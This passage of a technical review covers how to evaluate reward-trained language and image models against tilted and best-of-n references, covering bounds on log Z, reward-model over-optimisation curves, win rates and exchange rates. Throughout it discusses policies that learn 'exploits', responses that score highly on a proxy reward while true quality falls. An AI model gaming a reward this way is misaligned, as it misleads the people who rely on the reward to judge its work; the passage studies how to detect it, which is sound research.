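An artificial reward can test the sampler on full-length responses. The experimenter picks an unusual opening phrase, computes its base probability from the model's token probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 to responses that begin with it and 0 to all others. If the phrase has a probability of one in a million, it should begin half of the responses at λ = 13.8. A sampler that returns far fewer of these responses has failed the test, but one that passes could still miss exploits that become apparent only at the end of a response.

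### Bounding Z from both sides

Zhao and colleagues offer a check that computes a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The gap between the bounds puts an upper limit on how far the samples can be from p*, and the check does not require a known answer.

The simplest version uses batches of K responses and computes Ẑ, the average weight of the responses in each batch. The lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over many batches in which all K responses come from the base model. The upper bound is the average of log Ẑ over batches in which one response comes from p* and the other K − 1 come from the base model.

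To see why these are bounds, compare how likely a given batch is under the two procedures, with the response from p* in a random position. The second procedure makes the batch Ẑ/Z times as likely as the first. The average log of this ratio over batches of the second type is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative:

E₂[log Ẑ] − log Z ≥ 0

The average log of the inverse ratio over all-base batches is log Z − E₁[log Ẑ], which is non-negative for the same reason. Both bounds converge to log Z as K grows. Zhao and colleagues extend the argument to their sequential sampler.

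The response from p* has to be exact because it can supply kinds of response that are missing from the base samples. In the toy example at λ = 2, a typical batch of 500 base responses contains no exploits, but 36% of responses from p* are exploits. Averaged over many batches, the lower and upper bounds on log Z are 1.99 and 2.22, and the true value is 2.10. For the policy with 16.3% exploits, these bounds put the shortfall on the penalised objective between 0.34 and 0.46, and the correct value is 0.40. The gap of 0.23 nats between the bounds is also an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between p* and the distribution of a response resampled from 500 base draws.

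An approximate sample from the sampler under test cannot replace the exact one. If the sampler never finds exploits, both averages leave them out, and the supposed bounds can both be close to the same wrong value.

Exact samples are available in some cases. Zhao and colleagues tested a task in which the model must write 15 tokens that lead into a given continuation of 10 tokens. They let the model write all 25 tokens freely and treated the last 10 as the given continuation, so the first 15 were an exact sample from the target distribution for that continuation. This works because the experimenter doesn't choose the continuation in advance. There is no equivalent method for a fixed prompt with a learned reward.

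Rejection sampling, where it is practical, also gives exact samples. Zhao and colleagues used it with a small model that writes children's stories, keeping only stories to which a classifier gave a probability above 99% of being toxic. An exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Plain importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found no qualifying story, so its lower bound was poor. When a learned estimate of future toxicity guided the choice of tokens, the upper and lower bounds came close together with far fewer samples. The demonstration used real text, but from a very small model.

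No exact samples were available for a stronger target, which raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power. They are probably also unavailable for a strong tilt by a learned reward, whose maximum is usually unknown. The upper bound is therefore hardest to obtain for such strong targets, where an experimenter most needs it. The lower bound is always available and still gives a minimum for a policy's shortfall.

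### The same problem in GFlowNets

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build an object step by step and are trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward. If the reward is p0(y) exp(λ r(y)), the target is p*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is interested in them as a replacement for reinforcement learning that concentrates on a few high-reward outputs. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of AISI's research agenda, lists their evaluation as an open problem. Nobody knows an efficient way to measure how well a GFlowNet fits its target, because the target is hard to sample.

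The same agenda includes the problem Wu and Hilton posed in 2025 of estimating probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. A solution would help experimenters estimate how often the base model produces a suspected type of exploit, and from that work out how many draws a batch needs to include it.

Published measures of fit often avoid the difficulty by using small problems. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) divides the model's average reward by the average under the exact target and caps the result at 100%. This requires knowing the target's average, and even then a high score can be misleading. In the toy example, if each kind is a single response and λ = 2, a model that produced only exploits would have an average reward of 2.98, compared with 2.43 under the target, and so would score 100%.

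*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) proposes learning the model's KL divergence from partly built objects. Solving its training condition exactly gives the true divergence, but a learned approximation may be wrong about objects that were rare or absent in its training data. It can therefore miss an exploit for the same reason that a batch of 500 base responses does.

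## What trained policies look like beside a reference

Even with exact samples from a reference, an experimenter has to decide how strong the reference should be by matching it to the trained policy on some measure of optimisation. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

### Equal divergence or equal proxy reward

The usual starting point is Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment. They first fine-tuned their policies, GPT-3 models mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, on human demonstrations. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the team used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty.

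In both cases the true reward followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the base model's average true reward to zero. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: h = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: h = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are positive constants that differ between the two methods and between proxies. They found both forms by trial and error. The best-of-n curve, fitted to data up to n = 1,000, still held at n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the base model, where its slope would be infinite.

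Setting the derivatives to zero gives each method's peak, and the two methods decline differently after it. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's true reward at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to the base level at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

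True reward declined more gently with larger proxies under both methods. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true rewards was almost the same. This suggests that the gap depends more on the reward model than on the policy, although two policy sizes are limited evidence.

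Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to bring it down again. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and true reward and later reached a higher peak in true reward.

These are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 1,000 described a tornado and got a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and got a higher gold score than the sponge.

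Whether a KL penalty appears to help can depend on whether policies are compared at equal KL divergence or equal proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, penalised and unpenalised policies had the same true reward at equal divergence from the base model, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. But the penalised policy had a higher proxy reward at any given divergence. At equal proxy reward it has therefore moved less far, so it looks worse before the peak in true reward and better after it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

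The experiment is a limited guide to current practice for two reasons. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that human judges would notice. The comparison with best-of-n also used unpenalised training, which does not target a tilted distribution.

### Why KL divergence misleads

Best-of-n's divergence from the base model grows slowly, roughly as log n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the previous policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward.

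In the toy example, suppose that each kind of response comes in 100 equally likely wordings. A policy selects among the kinds as best-of-4 does, but always uses the same wording for each kind. Its average true reward is 0.93, the same as for best-of-4. The fixed wording adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to its KL divergence from the base model, for a total of 5.1 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence only at n of about 1,160, where 69% of its responses are exploits and its average true reward is −0.75. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence therefore makes the policy seem much more resistant to over-optimisation than best-of-n, although it differs from best-of-4 only in its fixed wording.

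The opposite error is also possible, because a change that could be very serious can produce a small KL divergence. If 1% of a policy's responses are of a kind that the base model produces once in a million tries, and the rest are unchanged, its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half of what the standard formula gives for best-of-2.

At equal KL divergence, the results of some comparisons are nearly certain in advance, because the tilt has the highest possible average proxy reward and best-of-n usually has almost the highest possible win rate. Aminian and colleagues note that best-of-n has often outperformed KL-regularised reinforcement learning in earlier studies of win rate against KL divergence. That result was almost guaranteed in any study that used the same reward to select the best-of-n answers and to judge the wins. Only the true reward can show whether the policy's answers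 are better or worse than the reference's.

### Later tests

Newer studies have mostly repeated the best-of-n half of the 2022 experiment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It reports that true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget. The fit was very close, with R² between 97% and 99%. While K is small, this agrees with the early part of the best-of-n curve, which is close to a straight line in d. Beyond a certain K, further divergence brings no more true reward unless the proxy gets more data. The return on data is low too. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which raises the limit on true reward by about 12%.

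The new law levels off where the older curves fall. The two are compatible if K is an upper limit that the optimiser need not reach, because an optimiser that stops at the peak does not enter the decline.

The new law describes best-of-n and tilted distributions, which only select among or reweight the base model's responses. The Gemma test by Duan and colleagues also used best-of-n. These results support using either distribution as a reference for studying a reward model, but they don't test the 2022 result's other claim, that a trained policy resembles best-of-n at equal proxy reward.

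### Win rates and quantiles

Proxy reward avoids the problem of irrelevant wording, but a few exploits with very high scores can raise its average even when most answers are ordinary. The average also gives more weight to prompts on which scores vary widely, and it isn't comparable between policies trained against reward models with different units.

Converting each score to its quantile among base responses to the same prompt removes the units. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantile the calibrated reward. Its average over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the base model.

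A reward model trained on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons scored 100 base responses to each of 10 prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. These raw scores differed from the responses' quantiles by 0.22 on average. Applying the same square, cube or square root to every prompt left the average error above 0.15, because the mismatch varied by prompt, so a raw score that is outstanding on one prompt can be ordinary on another. An adjustment based on each prompt's own quantiles reduced the error to 0.02.

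Balashankar and colleagues also give a version that needs only each prompt's median score. It raises every score to the power that turns the median into 0.5. If the median is 0.8, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.72. Policies trained on these adjusted rewards had higher win rates at a given KL divergence than policies from several standard methods.

The choice of scale changes the reference considerably, even in the toy example. The trained policy with 16.3% exploits has an average true reward of 0.02, and its nearest matches are:

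| Held equal | Best-of-n | Its true reward | Tilt | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | n = 4 | 0.93 | λ = 1.11 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence | n = 5 | 1.04 | λ = 1.31 | 0.76 |
| Win rate | n = 2 | 0.60 | λ = 0.66 | 0.60 |

The policy is worse than its reference in every row, by an estimated 0.58 to 1.02. Win rate gives the smallest estimated loss because it doesn't measure how far one response outscores another. An exploit beats a base response 99.95% of the time and an excellent response does so 97.45% of the time, so exploits raise the win rate only slightly more than excellent responses do, despite their high scores.

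Win rate is also not very useful for comparing strongly optimised policies, because it is close to 100% for all of them. Best-of-100 wins about 99.0% of comparisons and best-of-1,000 about 99.9%.

The full distribution of quantiles shows more than the average. The toy policy and best-of-2 both win about 61% of comparisons, but 16.3% of the policy's responses are in the top 0.1% of base responses by proxy reward, compared with 0.2% for best-of-2. An experimenter who read those top responses would find the exploits. Measuring the top 0.1% requires thousands of base responses per prompt, because with only 100, every response that outscores them all gets the same quantile.

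### Distance from the tilt in both directions

When the training objective has a KL penalty, the experimenter can skip the matching and measure how far the policy is from the tilted distribution it was meant to reach. Zhao and colleagues did this for small models, using their bounds on log Z. Each target was the base distribution multiplied by a probability, which is a tilt with λ = 1 and the log of that probability as the reward. One target favoured stories that a classifier rated as toxic, another favoured one-star product reviews, and the third came from the task, described earlier, of writing text that leads into a given continuation.

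They compared PPO, which minimises KL(π‖p*), with distributional policy gradient (DPG), a training method that minimises KL(p*‖π). They also tested a model that chose each token with the help of a learned twist, the estimate of future reward used in their sampler. Each cell gives KL(π‖p*) first and KL(p*‖π) second, in nats:

| | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Leading into a given text |
|---|---|---|---|
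| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Learned twist | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

On toxic stories, each training method did better in the direction it minimises. The third task shows why both directions matter. PPO is 4.5 nats closer to the target than the learned twist by the first number, but 5.2 nats further away by the second. PPO's responses were relatively plausible under the target, but it gave very low probability to much of what the target contains. Part of DPG's advantage on this task comes from its training data, which included exact samples from the target, while PPO learned only from its own samples.

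If a policy keeps only a part of the target p* that has probability m, with the right proportions inside that part, then KL(π‖p*) is log(1/m). Suppose the target gives equal probability to ten equally good proofs, and the policy produces one of them almost every time and each of the others once in a million. The policy has the same average reward as the target, and KL(π‖p*), which PPO minimises, is only 2.3 nats, while KL(p*‖π) is 10.1 nats.

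A policy can score higher than its target by dropping outputs with lower proxy reward. At λ = 2 in the toy example, a policy that produced only exploits would have dropped 64% of the target. Its average proxy reward would be 4, compared with 2.33 for the target, and KL(π‖p*) would be 1.0 nat. Neither the reward curve nor that divergence would look alarming. Finding out what a policy has dropped requires samples from the target, because the policy's own samples contain almost none of it.

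### What one trained sample is worth

A more practical comparison is the number of base samples needed to do as well as one sample from the trained policy. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) calls this number the exchange rate and measures it for image generators. The reward was an automatic check, not a learned model of preferences. An object detector and a colour classifier tested whether each image showed the objects, numbers, colours and positions specified in the prompt.

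The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained policy was a public version of it trained on this reward with GRPO and a small KL penalty. Bhatnagar tested both on 398 new prompts and counted an image as correct only if two automatic judges, a vision-language model and a second detector, both passed it. A single image from the base model was correct on 41.2% of prompts, and a single image from the trained policy on 68.0%. With a perfect picker, which selects a correct image whenever there is one, 7.5 images from the base model were enough to match one from the trained policy (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0).

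No perfect picker exists in practice. When another vision-language model picked the best of 16 base images, its choice was correct on 58.8% of prompts, and using 32 images raised this to 60.3%. The closest equivalent of a best-of-n reference is selection with the training reward itself, which Bhatnagar could test on 258 prompts. The image this reward picked from 16 base images was correct on 43.2% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained policy was correct on 54.6%. Selecting from 32 base images with the same reward also fell short of the trained policy, so training achieved more than selection did at that n.

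Nearly all of this advantage came from one type of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. Three people labelled images without knowing which model had made them. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen base image minus that of one trained image, in percentage points:

| Who chose the base image | All prompts | No position | Position |
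|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, from 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same, on new images | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| The two automatic judges, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The last row may favour the base model, because one person looked through each prompt's base images until one seemed correct. Every row still shows the same pattern. The average over all prompts depends mainly on how many of them specify a position, so a single exchange rate gives little information about any particular prompt.

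The automatic judges erred in opposite directions. On the images in the first row, people put the base model 5.5 points behind, the detector put it 10.8 points behind, and the vision-language judge put it 0.5 points ahead. The detector, which resembled the training reward, passed 89.7% of the correct trained images but only 78.9% of the correct base images. The vision-language judge, which resembled the picker, passed 34.7% of the wrong base images that the picker had chosen, compared with 18.8% of the wrong trained images. After correction for the many tests in the study, only the vision-language judge's difference from the human result remained statistically significant.

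The same thing could easily happen with text. A gold reward model that resembles the proxy may overrate a policy trained against that proxy, and one that resembles the model used for selection may overrate best-of-n responses. Neither error would show up in a test on randomly chosen responses, so human raters need to label some of the responses that selection or training produced.

Bhatnagar also tested whether the trained model behaves like a tilt. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, a tilt multiplies the odds of a correct image by exp(λ) on every prompt. The log-odds rose by 1.80 on average, which multiplies the odds by about six. But the rise differed greatly between prompts, and 69% of that variation was not due to sampling noise. Applying the average rise to every prompt predicts an accuracy of 61.5%, but the actual accuracy was 68.0%. No single λ describes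 this policy well, though some of the variation may come from measuring correctness with judges that were not the training reward.

### Prompts that base samples rarely solve

Given up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. (The 3 became 5 after the labellers agreed on rules for disputed cases.) Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries on the 20 prompts, and it solved half. Most of the rest combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

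A base model that fails a prompt 1,024 times in a row may still be able to solve it. A model with a success rate of one in 340 would fail that many times in a row about 5% of the time. Success after training is also consistent with a tilt. With a pass-or-fail reward, a tilt at λ = 9.2 raises a success rate of one in 10,000 to one half. Best-of-n is impractical for such prompts, but reweighting may still work.

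Earlier research cited by Bhatnagar found that language models trained on automatically checked rewards outperform their base models when each gets one attempt, but that the base models often catch up when each gets many. Other work in the field suggests that longer training can enable models to solve new problems. In the image study, the trained model stayed ahead, though its lead in the share of prompts solved fell from 26.8 percentage points with one attempt to 11.8 with 32.

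With more attempts, the base model can catch up because the trained policy may no longer solve some problems that the base model solves occasionally. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained policy always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained policy averages 50% and the base model 16%. With 100 attempts, the trained policy is still at 50% and the base model reaches 93%. This comparison counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it assumes that a correct attempt is always selected when there is one.

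### What a gap can mean

A difference between a policy and its reference has several possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

When a trained policy differs from the reference, the first thing to check is the sampler, because even a perfectly trained policy will appear to have added any rare responses that the sampler missed. If the gap between the policy and the reference changes as the sampler gets more computation, the samples were not yet reliable. Best-of-n is a useful control because its samples are exact, although its distribution differs from the reference.

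The assumed λ may also be wrong. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies training that periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with the current policy. If each round is carried out exactly, the values of λ add up, as in the image-generator runs described earlier. In the toy example, two rounds at λ = 1 give the tilt at λ = 2, with 36% exploits. An experimenter who compared this result with the tilt at λ = 1, which has 3% exploits, would wrongly blame the training procedure for the other 33 points. The effect can be large in practice, and in the paper's tests on mathematical problems, replacing the reference model raised the average score from 32.96 to 46.58.

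The optimality condition they use offers a way to check λ. If a policy is a tilt, then for any response to a given prompt

log(π(y)/p0(y)) = λ r(y) − log Z

Plotting the log ratio against the reward should therefore give a straight line whose slope is the λ that the policy reached. This requires the probabilities from both models but not Z. For the toy policy, the log ratios at rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4 are −0.26, 0, 0 and 5.09. A straight line through the first and last points would put the middle two at 1.08 and 2.41, so no λ fits this policy. The plot should include responses from the base model as well as the policy's own, or it will miss responses the policy has stopped producing.

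A policy may fall short of the optimum of its own objective because training is incomplete. If so, J should keep rising as training continues, and the policy should move closer to the tilt. If J has stopped rising and the log ratios are still far from a line, more of the same training is unlikely to help. The model may be unable to represent the target, or the update rule may favour something other than the reward.

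Faults in the reward model affect the policy and the reference alike, so they are the likely explanation when both have a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail, and use two of them to interpret their curves. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selection picks up some of each. The true reward then rises by the proxy's gain times

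Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(noise))

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. This noise makes the proxy overestimate the true reward but never makes the true reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores no longer track quality.

Finally, the policy may have a higher true reward than the reference because training found good responses that are rare in base samples. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, one response from a trained policy can earn nearly as much reward as the best of K responses from the policy that generated its training data. The data-generating policy can also improve during training, so the final policy may produce better responses than best-of-n finds at a practical n. The prompts about positions look like a case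 of this. A high proxy reward can't confirm it, because a newly discovered exploit would also score highly, and an ordinary batch of base samples would contain neither the exploit nor the good responses.
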